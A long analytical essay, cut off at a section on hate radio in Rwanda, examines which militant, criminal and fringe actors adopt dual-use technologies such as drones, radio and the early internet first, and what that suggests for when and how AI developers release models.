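# Which actors adopt dual-use technologies first, and what that predicts for AI misuse

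## What counts as adopting a dual-use technology early?

A dual-use technology has ordinary beneficial uses, but people can also use it to do harm. Examples include radio, the internet, encryption, cryptocurrency, small drones and artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who bought a radio or a drone wanted it for harmless purposes, such as listening to music or filming holidays. Militants, criminals and fringe movements bought them too, sometimes years after everyone else and sometimes well before. Which of these actors move first, and how quickly, now matters to the companies that build AI models, because they have to decide when to release a model and to whom.

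Specialists seem to give opposite answers about who adopts dual-use technologies early. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, a study of how militants take up consumer technology, is subtitled "Violent Non-State Actors as Deadly Early Adopters". An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has a section headed "Fewer lead, most follow". Both use drones as an example. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "early", which is unclear unless a writer specifies what the adopter is being compared with and what it is doing with the technology.

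### Two meanings of dual use

Governments use the term mainly for export control, and their definitions differ. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the US export rules) applies the label to an item that has civilian uses but could also be used by terrorists, armed forces or the makers of weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's regulation, gives a narrower definition, which covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. It mentions terrorism only as one of the public-security reasons for which a member state may restrict the export of an item that is not on the EU's common list.

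A fraudster who clones a voice and a movement that recruits over shortwave radio both fall largely outside these definitions, so we need a wider sense of the term. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies both the narrower and the wider sense to AI, which people can put to civilian and military uses and, more broadly, to beneficial and harmful ends. The wider sense suits a history of misuse better because much of the harm in that history is fraud, propaganda or recruitment.

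American policy briefly used a third, much narrower definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose AI model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Its examples included models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction and models that enable powerful cyberattacks. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Trump administration repealed the order on its first day in office.

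### The actors

A "violent non-state actor" is any person or group that uses violence and is not a government, including terrorist groups, insurgencies, cartels, gangs and lone attackers. They differ in what they want from a new tool and in the resources they have to use it. A terrorist group uses violence to frighten an audience for a political end, so publicity can matter to it as much as damage. An insurgency fights a government for territory, and the territory it holds can provide workshops, supply routes and room to practise. Cartels and gangs use violence to protect a business. A lone attacker has only his own money, skill and patience. These types overlap, and Islamic State at its height was both a terrorist group and an insurgency.

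Fraudsters mostly don't use violence. They care about volume, because a trick that works once in a thousand tries is still profitable if each try costs almost nothing. A fringe group is a movement whose views keep it out of mainstream channels, whether or not it is violent. It typically needs a way to reach people or receive money that no editor, platform or bank can shut down.

States have engineers and budgets, so they often have a technology long before anyone else does, and they also pass it on to groups they sponsor. Kreps (2021) wrote in *Democratizing Harm* that until a few years earlier, only well-resourced states and the groups they sponsored could develop and deploy AI-driven drones, cyberattacks or online influence campaigns, but that cheap commercial products had since made these available to other non-state actors. A militant group with a state sponsor therefore belongs in a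 different class from one that has to acquire technology on its own, even if the two are otherwise similar.

### Rogers's curve

The standard vocabulary of early and late adoption comes from the rural sociologist Everett Rogers. His book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) combined some 500 studies from farming, medicine, education and other fields into a general account of how new things spread. He drew partly on Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of how Iowa farmers took up hybrid corn. The change took more than ten years, and most farmers at first planted the new seed on only a fraction of their land.

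The cumulative share of a population that has adopted an innovation follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people try it first. Others watch and copy them if it works, so adoption speeds up, then slows when few people are left to adopt. The number of new adopters in each period, which is the slope of the S, forms a bell curve. Rogers treated this curve as a normal distribution and divided it at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date, which gives five categories of fixed size. The shares and attitudes below follow *US and UK Consumer Adoption of Cultivated Meat*, a market study that applies these categories to a new food.

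| Category | Share | Date of adoption, relative to the average | Typical attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before | Eager for new products, willing to pay extra |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two standard deviations before | Comfortable with change; later groups look to them |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation before | Want to see the product work for others |
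| Late majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation after | Much the same, but later |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one standard deviation after | May adopt only under strong social pressure |

(Rogers came to regret the word "laggards" and wished for a less "inherently negative" label, according to *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals*.)

Rogers's adopter categories are harder to apply to clandestine groups than to farmers. Each category is a share of a population, so applying them requires knowing the population's size. Discussing medical practice in *Translating research into practice*, the diffusion specialist James Dearing said that researchers need to know the total number of potential adopters to tell how far an innovation has spread. Nobody has a complete list of the world's militant groups, still less of its would-be fraudsters. The population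 may also be very small, and among 40 groups, Rogers's innovator category would contain only one.

Another problem is that Rogers defines his categories as shares of a population, so every population has a first 2.5 percent who count as innovators. Calling some terrorists innovators is therefore informative only if they are compared with people who aren't terrorists. The same goes for claims that most terrorists adopt late. The CREST article notes that about 85 percent of any market adopts in the middle or late part of the cycle, and presents violent groups as mostly following that pattern. But the 85 percent is just the sum of Rogers's last three categories, so it would hold for any population. The article's view is better supported by its cases and by Audrey Kurth Cronin's argument that most violent groups wait until a technology is cheap, available, proven and easy to use.

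The curve is also hard to use for prediction, because adopters can be sorted into its categories only after the technology has finished spreading. Halfway through, nobody can tell whether the tenth known user was an innovator or part of the majority.

### Early compared with what?

Adoption lag is the time between a technology's general availability and a given actor's use of it. For a group without a state sponsor, general availability starts with the first product that an ordinary buyer can afford and operate. This is a fairer starting point than the invention, which would make nearly every non-state actor late because laboratories and armies often hold a technology for years before anyone else can get it.

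Comparing a group with the general public shows whether it was ahead of the society around it. In 1984, the Ku Klux Klan leader Louis Beam set up a computer bulletin board for white supremacists. According to CREST, fewer than 10 percent of Americans owned a computer at the time. Rogers's innovators and early adopters together make up the first 16 percent of adopters, so Beam was early on this measure.

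A forecaster can also compare rival groups to look for what leads some to adopt earlier than others. If the groups can buy the same products at the same prices but adopt them years apart, they must differ in some other way.

Early adoption can also be measured relative to defenders, such as police, armies, and the companies that make the product. A group that is late on every other measure can still do great damage if defenders have no countermeasure ready, while even the first adopter in the world can achieve little if they do. This comparison probably matters most for preventing harm, but it is also the hardest to put a date on because countermeasures tend to arrive piecemeal.

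### First use, routine use and effective use

What counts as use is also ambiguous. First use is the first recorded attempt. Routine use is repeated use as a normal part of an actor's activity. Effective use is use that measurably improves the actor's results. An actor can take a long time to move from one to the next, as the Iowa farmers did with their trial plots, and some never get past the first attempt. Routine use may not be effective, since people sometimes keep using tools that don't help them.

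Militants and criminals hide much of what they do, so their first recorded attempt to use a technology may come well after their actual first attempt. If the recorded date is right, the measured lag for first use is therefore an upper limit on the true lag.

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* describes a four-stage path that shows how far first use by violent groups can precede effective use. A group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails. Manufacturers then improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits from each improvement. At some point its success rate rises sharply. Companies and governments respond with countermeasures, and the outcome from there is uncertain. On this account, "deadly early adopters" are early to use a technology but, almost by definition, bad at using it at first, because effective use depends on the manufacturers' later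 improvements.

The purpose of the use also matters. Operational use means using a technology to plan, prepare or carry out attacks, rather than for propaganda, recruitment or fundraising. A group may well use a device for filming years before using it to fight.

### One group, early and late

Islamic State's use of drones shows how much these choices matter. In August 2014, before it captured Tabqa Air Base in Syria, the group released footage it had shot from a drone. *On the Horizon* (2025), a history of militant drone use from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives that date and the dates in the table below for Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group. *Moving Targets* (2025), also from the Center, gives the date and price of the first DJI Phantom, the camera drone that made aerial filming easy for ordinary buyers. The figure for the American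 public is from the Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2017).

| Compared with | Benchmark | Islamic State's footage of August 2014 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military technology | Israel guides an airstrike with a drone, 1992 | 22 years later | Late |
| An affordable product | DJI sells the Phantom for $629, 2013 | About a year later | Early |
| The general public | 8% of Americans own a drone, May 2017 | Nearly three years earlier | Early |
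| A rival group | Hezbollah flies a drone over northern Israel, 2004 | Ten years later | Late |

Two of these verdicts are less certain than they look. Pew asked individuals whether they personally owned a drone, while Islamic State was an organisation, which needs only one enthusiast. If 8 percent of people own a drone, a random set of 30 people has a 92 percent chance of including at least one owner, so groups will tend to beat the public on this measure without being especially innovative. The verdict on rivals depends on which rivals are compared. Hezbollah had Iranian help, and Islamic State looks like a pioneer next to groups that had to buy their equipment on the open market.

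Whether an actor counts as an early adopter also depends on the level of use. Islamic State was filming with drones about a year after the Phantom came out. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the group first killed with a drone in October 2016, roughly three years after the Phantom, when explosives hidden in one killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it, and in January 2017 it published a video with nearly a dozen examples of munitions dropped from modified quadcopters. The video is reasonable evidence of routine armed use.

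The drones' effectiveness is disputed, even between two articles from the same centre. *On the Horizon* says they improved reconnaissance and made attacks more precise and artillery fire more accurate. *Moving Targets* accepts that they caused alarm and delayed operations, but argues that they did little serious damage and that American jamming largely countered them. Both could be right if the drones were more useful for observation than for bombing. The more impressive claims warrant some caution, though, because some of the evidence is Islamic State's own video, and *On the Horizon* itself notes that the group's propaganda exaggerated how well its drones worked.

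### Why AI developers need the distinctions

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps a good deal more control over it than a drone maker keeps over a drone it has sold. It can add safeguards that stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans. It can also use staged release, giving the model to successively wider groups of users and deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. If a developer could foresee who will misuse a model first, and for what, it could match its safeguards and release dates to those people and uses.

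Each kind of early adoption matters for a different decision. If fraudsters first try a model within days of its launch, fraud monitoring has to work on launch day. If violent groups try a model early but fail with it for years, the company can treat those failures as a warning and has time to act. If effective use comes quickly, the company has to act before release. Above all, the company needs to estimate how long after general availability effective harmful use will begin, and compare that with the time defenders need to prepare.

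The estimate has to be more accurate for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. An overly cautious estimate also does harm. Brundage and colleagues wanted to prevent malicious use partly so that it would not delay the benefits of AI, and keeping a release narrow for too long itself delays those benefits.

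The same authors gave a reason to be careful with forecasts based on past adopters. They expected AI to take over work that normally requires human labour and expertise, which would lower the cost of attacks and let more people carry them out. Some of these people would have no record with earlier technologies, because they lacked the labour or expertise to use them. CREST warns that counterterrorism staff risk a dangerous blind spot if they assume that every group is a late adopter. A developer could make the same mistake by planning a release schedule around the typical group and overlooking an early adopter like Louis Beam.

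## Why do some groups take up a technology before others?

Availability alone can't explain why some groups adopt a technology years before others that could also get it. Louis Beam had no special access to computers in 1984, and Islamic State's rivals could have bought the same camera drones. Researchers have proposed explanations based on caution, trial and error, capacity, need, profit and ties between groups. These explanations overlap, and a single case can fit several of them, but they imply different early adopters. None has much evidence behind it. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, a workshop report, opens by acknowledging that innovation is a constant of terrorism but that researchers know little about how terrorists innovate.

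### Caution

According to Audrey Kurth Cronin, a professor of international security, most experts regard terrorists and insurgents as conservative and expect them to stick with guns and bombs. The reasoning is that a clandestine group can't rehearse much without attracting attention and may lose members it can't replace if an attack fails, so it does better to let other people discover a product's faults.

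Cronin wrote *Power to the People* (2019) to find out whether terrorists would stay this conservative. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a short summary of her argument, she distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. In a closed one, scientific or military elites can restrict a technology because it is secret, expensive and hard to develop. Her examples are radar and nuclear weapons. In an open one, members of the public can buy the technology, pass it on and find new uses for it. She dates the present open revolution to about 1993, when the US government deliberately shared much of what its research programmes had produced. She thinks the last comparable period was the late nineteenth century.

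Alfred Nobel meant dynamite for industry, and governments hesitated to regulate it because railways and mines relied on it. Competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties. Stiles (2023), in *Book Review − Power to the People*, relays Cronin's finding that most dynamite attacks in Europe took place within 200 miles of a high-explosives factory, although that radius covers much of industrial Europe. The Soviet Union, by contrast, initially kept the Kalashnikov rifle to itself, withholding it even from its North Korean ally during the Korean War. The rifle spread around the world only after Moscow began handing it out and other countries began making it. T. X. Hammes, who reviewed Cronin's book for War on the Rocks, attributed the spread of both weapons to their low cost and high usefulness.

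Cronin lists ten traits that make a technology attractive to violent non-state actors: it is cheap, accessible, sold to the public, usable without much training, portable, easy to hide, effective, free of early faults, modifiable and suited to several purposes. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published an older list in 2007, under the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Their list comes from situational crime prevention, which studies what makes a crime easy to commit rather than what makes a person commit it. The COPS Office's *Policing Terrorism* includes a brief on MURDEROUS weapons for American police chiefs.

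Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin apply both lists to generative AI in CTC Sentinel (2026), but acknowledge that nobody has empirically tested or validated either one. Deborah Avant pointed out in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a debate with Cronin about the book for the scholarly network H-Diplo, that almost all the traits that suit terrorists also suit beneficial users. A bicycle, for example, has about eight of Cronin's ten traits. Testing whether the traits predict violent use would not be easy, because someone would have to list all the technologies that have them and count how many of them violent groups ignored.

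Avant also asked why Cronin had picked dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin replied that she wanted to explain two technologies with an outsized effect on political violence, and that she had also examined why explosives such as ballistite, guncotton and gelignite failed to catch on. Comparing explosives helps, but it can't show why only one of two groups that could get dynamite used it. Avant's complaint that Cronin trusts states too much, and neglects what technology does for malevolent ones, matters less for this question. Cronin answered that she had described many abuses by states, but that her subject was how non-state actors innovate.

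The other reviewers questioned Cronin's choice of groups. Jennifer Spindel thought she had written too much about jihadists. Cronin accepted this, explaining that until 2019 Islamic State had been the most innovative terrorist group in its use of accessible digital technology. Randall Law regretted that she had used a standard history of terrorism in four waves, which leaves out the Ku Klux Klan and its allies after the American Civil War. As Law said, her framework doesn't depend on the four waves. But anyone who used them to list early adopters would miss the tradition that produced Louis Beam.

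In affordance theory, what a product offers depends on who is using it. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular animal, so one tree can be food, a lookout or an escape route. In technology, an affordance is what a tool lets a given user do, whatever its maker intended. The CTC Sentinel article gives the example of the Memopark, a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that it also made a cheap and reliable bomb timer. Any motorist could buy one, but seeing this use took a group that was already making bombs. Affordances can be hidden, as this one was, or false, when a tool seems to offer something it can't deliver. False affordances presumably explain some early failures.

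If caution explains when groups adopt a technology, violent groups should adopt it well after ordinary consumers. According to Stiles's summary, Cronin holds that violent groups mostly rely on second- or third-wave technology, which they buy, steal or repurpose. Cronin's own example, dynamite, fits this less well than one might expect. Armies found it too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, and terrorists used it for small bombs before armies did.

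### Trial and error

Early users may learn through their failures. In *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, Matt Shear and David Jones describe four stages: early adoption, iteration, breakthrough and competition. During iteration, the group adapts its methods as the product improves. The researchers compare a group's first attempts to a software firm's "minimum viable product", which the firm releases in a barely adequate state to learn from users' complaints. Groups put up with the failures because keeping the same methods is dangerous when police adapt and rival groups compete for the same money and recruits.

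Islamic State's use of social media is one of their two main cases. The officials who first recruited sympathisers abroad were careless about security, and police arrested a high proportion of the recruits. Later the group developed "virtual plotters", who used encrypted messages to guide and encourage attackers from a distance. Governments then coordinated their response, and social media companies removed accounts and content.

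No single group's history can refute this curve, so it is hard to say what would count against it. Gartenstein-Ross and his co-authors say that the curve is not deterministic. A group may fail early and never recover, or its first effort may be "a stunning success" followed by disappointments. They call Anwar al-Awlaki, the al-Qaeda preacher who recruited through YouTube sermons, stunningly successful at the stage where the curve predicts failure. The competition stage can end in any way. This matters because they also used the curve to forecast what violent groups would do with AI.

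A large set of cases could refute the idea that violent groups usually fail with a technology first and improve later. If the idea is right, early attempts should succeed less often than later ones across all the groups that tried the technology. A researcher would have to define success beforehand and include the groups that gave up, because a sample of survivors will tend to show improvement even if most groups didn't improve. Many groups don't last long enough to improve. The political scientist David Rapoport claimed in 1992 that 90 percent of terrorist groups disappear within a year, though later research cited in the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025) puts the share closer to half.

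The mechanism can also be tested by comparing a group that has flown drones for five years with one that buys its first today. The newcomer should do about as well if manufacturers' improvements matter most, because both groups now have the same product, but clearly worse if practice matters most. An early start gives a lasting advantage only to the extent that practice matters.

### Capacity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz devised adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book, the theory's two conditions for adoption are the money to buy or build the innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it.

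Suicide bombing separates the financial barriers to adoption from the organisational ones. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), notes that money is no obstacle, with a common estimate of $150 a bomb. The organisational demands are much greater. A group has to find people who are willing to kill themselves, train them differently and replace them afterwards. It also has to overcome resistance from members whose standing depends on the old methods. Horowitz therefore expected young groups, which have fewer routines to protect, to adopt the tactic more readily than old ones.

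He tested this on 233 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest model, a logistic regression, the coefficient on a group's age in years is −0.066. Each extra year therefore multiplies the odds that the group ever used suicide attacks by *e*^(−0.066), or about 0.94, and ten extra years roughly halve them. With controls for motive, region and links to al-Qaeda, the coefficient shrinks to −0.048, and ten years reduce the odds by a little over a third. Nearly all of the effect comes from religious groups. Their estimated probability of adoption falls from 50–60 percent in the first five years to 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For non-religious groups, the probability starts at no more than 7.5 percent and does not change significantly with age.

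Horowitz's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (FPRI, 2008) likens three of the best-known groups, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, to successful businesses stuck in their old routines. Of these, only the PLO's Fatah faction ever adopted suicide terrorism, after almost two decades.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reanalysed Horowitz's case of suicide attacks and concluded that it fails to support his theory. They object partly to how he measured a group's age. He counted from its founding to 2006, even if it had already dissolved, so a group that formed in 1983 and dissolved a year later counts as 23 years old. The variable therefore records when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*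 (2015), they argue that nobody can tell from this whether newer groups were more flexible or whether 9/11 and the war on terror created groups that wanted to use suicide attacks.

They also object that Horowitz assumes that every group that did not adopt the tactic was unable to, when some may not have wanted to. As a rough measure of incentive, they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, because a well-armoured enemy is harder to hit by ordinary means. The theory's key variable then lost statistical significance at the 5 percent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that tanks have little to do with attacks on static targets such as police stations, which seems fair. He also said his theory's core prediction was a difference between groups formed before and after 1981. This second reply does not help him much, because a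 group's founding date reflects the conditions in which it developed at least as much as its bureaucracy.

Culture may matter too. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* draws on case studies, surveys and experiments to argue that a collectivist culture makes the tactic easier to adopt because attackers are easier to recruit.

Capacity still matters, and Gilli and Gilli themselves think that organisational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. The obstacles are also easier to see with hardware. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, lists technical skill, money, territory and state support among the things that help a group innovate. Territory gives a group somewhere to experiment and a route for supplies, while a state sponsor can provide advanced equipment that the group could not make or buy. Money alone may achieve little. Al-Qaeda recruited scientists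 and built laboratories in the hope of carrying out chemical, biological or nuclear attacks but failed, which the Council of Europe cites as evidence that funds don't guarantee expertise.

However, some kinds of capacity, such as wealth, skills and territory, favour large, established groups, while another kind, flexibility, favours young ones. Anyone who decides which kind mattered after seeing who adopted can explain any result. Horowitz therefore wrote that researchers must measure capacity before the innovation appears.

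### Need

A movement that has lost access to ordinary banks, newspapers and social media may accept a slow, awkward and unreliable substitute because it has no alternative, while one that still has access has little reason to put up with an unfamiliar tool. This is the main reason to expect fringe groups to adopt early, including those with little money and no violent intentions. If need drives adoption, these groups should adopt new tools soon after a bank or platform excludes them, and they should favour tools that replace what they lost.

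Pressure can also push violent groups to adopt new technology. Dass counts adversity, in the form of a stronger enemy or a shortage of weapons, among the causes of innovation. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen took up drones in mid-2023, when it was in decline and its leader, Khaled Batarfi, wanted to improve its image. According to the Council of Europe, removals by large social media platforms have typically led terrorists to try smaller ones. Trials can also encourage others to switch to tools such as encryption, because they reveal how investigators caught the defendants. In the Gillises' statistical analysis, groups that fought more heavily mechanised countries were more likely to use suicide attacks, which also suggests that need played a part.

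Nearly every violent group is under pressure, so pressure alone can't explain why only a few innovate. Pressure can also make innovation harder. The Council of Europe observes that groups in permissive surroundings have more freedom to innovate but often less need, since they can already get weapons and move money. If both effects are real, groups under moderate pressure should innovate most, but this prediction is hard to use without a good measure of pressure, which no one has.

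The history of suicide bombing also fits poorly with the idea that groups innovate because they have run out of options. Horowitz notes that Hezbollah's campaigns came when it was relatively strong, that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka used the tactic alongside many others, and that al-Qaeda chose it before the United States attacked Afghanistan. Groups that want a new method can also fail to adopt it, as the Colombian guerrillas of the FARC reportedly did with suicide bombing.

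### Profit

Criminals usually find out quickly whether a new tool is profitable. A fraudster can try one on a thousand people this week and drop it next week if it brings in no money. A propagandist has no such measure and may wait months to learn whether a message persuaded anyone. Because criminals get quick feedback and have earnings to reinvest, they should adopt a technology before ideologues do wherever it makes or saves money.

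Cryptocurrency is the clearest example. The Council of Europe reports that criminals of many kinds have used it widely since Bitcoin appeared in 2009, because it seemed anonymous and was at first not subject to the money-laundering checks that banks carry out. Terrorists also need to move money across borders secretly, but their use of it grew only gradually over the following decade and a half. Unstable prices and the difficulty of turning coins into cash help explain why they were slower. Criminals faced the same problems, but presumably they tolerated them when the profit was large enough.

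Criminals may adopt new tools before militants partly because there are more of them. Suppose that 10,000 fraudsters and 100 militants each have the same chance of being the first to misuse a new tool. The first user will be a fraudster 99 times out of 100, even though fraudsters are no more innovative than militants. Showing that profit matters therefore requires comparing the share of criminals who have adopted a tool by a given date with the share of militants who have. Reliable figures for these shares are scarce, because nobody knows how many would-be fraudsters or militants there are.

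Profit also does little to explain why groups adopt technologies for uses that earn no money. Beam's bulletin board let white supremacists reach one another, which mattered more to them than it would to a fraudster. Ideologues may well adopt a technology first when the reward is an audience.

### Ties to other groups

Some skills are hard to learn from a manual. In the mid-1990s, al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but Osama bin Laden still sent some commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep theological differences between the groups. Al-Qaeda was then preparing the attacks that became the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Horowitz calls this direct diffusion, in which one group trains another. Hamas seems to have learned this way after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992. In indirect diffusion,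 a group copies something it has only heard about, as Hamas did with a device the Tamil Tigers had developed.

Horowitz's statistics suggest that ties to other groups mattered a good deal. After controlling for other factors, he found that groups with a strong link to al-Qaeda had about 6.5 times the odds of adopting suicide bombing. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important outside influence on innovation and cites Islamic State, which in late 2024 sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its affiliate around Lake Chad to operate drones.

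Ties between groups explain how an innovation spreads better than who uses it first, because a network can spread an innovation only after somebody has made it. Ties may also result from the decision to adopt rather than cause it. Bin Laden had already decided on a major attack when he sent his people to Hezbollah, and groups that sought out al-Qaeda may have done so because they shared its taste for spectacular violence. The internet has probably weakened the effect of these ties as well. In 2001 three alleged IRA members travelled to Colombia, where a court later convicted them of training the FARC in explosives. The Council of Europe notes that militants can now find much of such instruction online, without the risk of meeting anyone.

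### What each explanation predicts

Cases where the explanations predict different first adopters are the most useful for choosing between them. If a poor and isolated movement adopts a tool before richer, better-connected ones, that favours need over capacity and ties as the explanation. Early adoption by a rich group with a state sponsor and a desperate military position is much less informative, because need, capacity and ties would all predict it.

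| Explanation | Who should come first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Ordinary consumers, with violent groups following once a product is cheap and dependable | Violent groups regularly using immature products |
| Trial and error | Groups that start early, fail and persist | Success rates that don't rise over time when the count includes groups that gave up |
| Capacity | For costly or difficult tools, groups with money, skills, territory or a sponsor; for cheap tools that upset routines, young groups | Poor groups leading on costly tools, or old groups changing routines as fast as young ones |
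| Need | Groups that have lost access to banks, media or platforms, or that face a much stronger enemy | Groups with good alternatives adopting just as early |
| Profit | Criminals, wherever a tool makes or saves money | Ideologues adopting such tools at the same rate or sooner |
| Ties | After the first user, the groups in contact with it | Isolated groups adopting as soon as connected ones |

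## Who took up radio and the early internet first?

Radio and computer networks both let people reach an audience without an editor's permission. If exclusion from newspapers and broadcasters makes groups adopt such technologies early, excluded groups should have been among the early users of both. The table gives the lag for seven uses, counted from roughly when suitable equipment came on the market.

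| Actor and use | First recorded use | Equipment available from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish rebels: Morse announcement to ships | April 1916 | About 1900 (commercial ship sets) | About 16 years |
| American rum-runners: coded radio | By December 1925 | Early 1920s (small transmitters) | A few years at most |
| Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN): Voice of Algeria | December 1956 | 1920 (public broadcasting) | 36 years |
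| Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), Rwanda: hate broadcasts | July 1993 | 1920 | 73 years |
| American white supremacists: computer bulletin boards | 1984 | 1978 (first public board) | 6 years |
| Stormfront: white supremacist website | Spring 1995 | 1993 (easy graphical browsers) | About 2 years |
| Jihadist groups: websites | About 1996 | 1993 | About 3 years |

RTLM, the latest adopter in the table, was by far the most destructive. In these cases, at least, how early an actor adopted a means of communication was a poor guide to how much harm it did.

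### An announcement to passing ships

In April 1916, Irish republicans seized the General Post Office and other buildings in Dublin and declared a republic. Britain was at war and censored the news, so the rebels hoped that a ship would pick up their radio announcement and relay it to America, but they had no transmitter. In *Statement by Witness*, his 1950 account, Fergus O'Kelly said that he and his friends had built a receiver, partly from a gramophone motor, but could not make a transmitter. Two trained operators set off for Kerry to get equipment from a wireless station there, and one of them drowned when his car took a wrong turn into the sea.

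On Easter Monday, O'Kelly took about six men into the Irish School of Wireless, which the army had sealed at the start of the war. They put up a new aerial under sniper fire and connected the school's transmitter, a standard ship's set. According to timeline.ie's *Radio and the 1916 Rising*, they began transmitting on Tuesday, 25 April, announcing the republic and falsely claiming to hold the whole city. They repeated the message for hours on the wavelength merchant ships used, but couldn't get a receiver working, so they never knew whether anyone had heard. Shellfire drove them out on Wednesday.

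Few people probably heard the message. The Bureau of Military History's *Statement by Witness* (1949) records enquiries by Ireland's official history project, which believed that the transmitter's range was at most 300 miles. The editors of two Irish-American newspapers knew of nobody in the United States who had received the message. This is weak evidence, since the editors were answering 33 years after it was sent and a ship might have heard the signal without passing it on. American stations were already broadcasting when the message was sent, although the media theorist Marshall McLuhan called it the first radio broadcast.

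Censorship explains why the rebels wanted a transmitter, but many other movements also faced censorship in 1916. The rebels also had Joseph Plunkett, a leader of the rising who had been keen on wireless since his youth. O'Kelly recalled in RTÉ's *Take The Post Office* that Plunkett understood how important radio could be in a rebellion. The case fits the enthusiast explanation best, though exclusion explains the motive.

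### Rum-runners and codebreakers

Smugglers took up radio faster. Mowry (2014), in *Listening to the Rumrunners*, a National Security Agency history, writes that criminals adopted small transmitters as soon as these became practical in the 1920s. During Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, ships loaded with liquor waited outside American waters for fast boats to bring it ashore. The owners could use radio to tell a ship where to meet the boats and to change the place if a patrol came near.

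The Coast Guard opened a listening post in New York in October 1925 and intercepted its first message from a rum-runner on 4 December. It had been listening for only seven weeks, so smugglers had probably been using radio for some time. The post had no shortwave receivers, so it couldn't detect when smugglers moved to shortwave. By August 1930, officials knew of about 103 illegal stations between Maine and Florida, 45 of them on land. One station in Newark directed nine ships that brought in liquor worth six to seven million dollars a month.

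Profit explains this case well. One syndicate paid its head of radio $10,000 a year, two and a half times what the Coast Guard proposed to pay its chief codebreaker. An operation's size seems to have mattered less at the start. Elizebeth Friedman, a codebreaker, recalls in The Mob Museum's *Elizebeth Friedman* that early coded messages usually came from ambitious individuals rather than organised groups. Large syndicates took over the business later.

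The Bureau of Prohibition hired Friedman in April 1927, and she cleared the Coast Guard's backlog of coded messages within two months. The smugglers responded with better codes. On the West Coast they had used two general systems in 1927 and 1928, but by 1930 nearly every ship had its own. Friedman and a single clerk still solved about 12,000 messages between 1928 and 1930. According to the NSA, this led to 650 prosecutions. One syndicate learned from a leak that the Coast Guard could read its short messages, and it promptly banned messages of fewer than twelve words.

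Radio made smuggling easier to run but also easier to prosecute. When the leaders of the biggest syndicate went on trial in New Orleans in 1933, the government had to connect them with ships they had never boarded, and it used decoded radio messages to do so. The prosecutor doubted that he could have won without the messages.

Radio's effect on the amount of smuggling is harder to judge. Around 1930 Frank Gorman, the head of Coast Guard intelligence, wrote that on the East Coast the service could do little more than annoy the smugglers, whose foreign ships had increased from 103 to 138 in a year. He expected that mastering their radio traffic would halve smuggling from the high seas. But he was asking for a larger codebreaking unit at the time, and demand for liquor would have kept ships coming even without radio.

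### The Voice of Algeria

The FLN began its revolt against French rule in 1954 and launched the Voice of Algeria in December 1956. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who had joined the movement, wrote in his 1959 essay "This Is the Voice of Algeria" that most Algerians had shown little interest in radio when it offered only French stations, but bought up the entire stock of sets within twenty days of hearing about the new one. The French jammed the signal. One listener would press his ear to the set and tell the room what he had made out, and the others would fill the gaps with victories they made up. Fanon thought that even listening to static made people feel part of the revolution.

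Fanon worked for the FLN and gave no audience figures. Even if he was right about the rush to buy sets, the rush shows that the station had an audience but not that it won people over. Families who spent scarce money on a radio to hear the rebels probably sympathised with them already.

Exclusion is a plausible motive here too, since the French controlled broadcasting in Algeria. But it can't explain the timing, because Algerian nationalists had been shut out of French radio for decades. The FLN now had a war to report and a friendly neighbour in Morocco, which had become independent earlier in 1956. The FLN operated its first transmitter there because it could not safely do so in Algeria.

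### Hate radio in Rwanda

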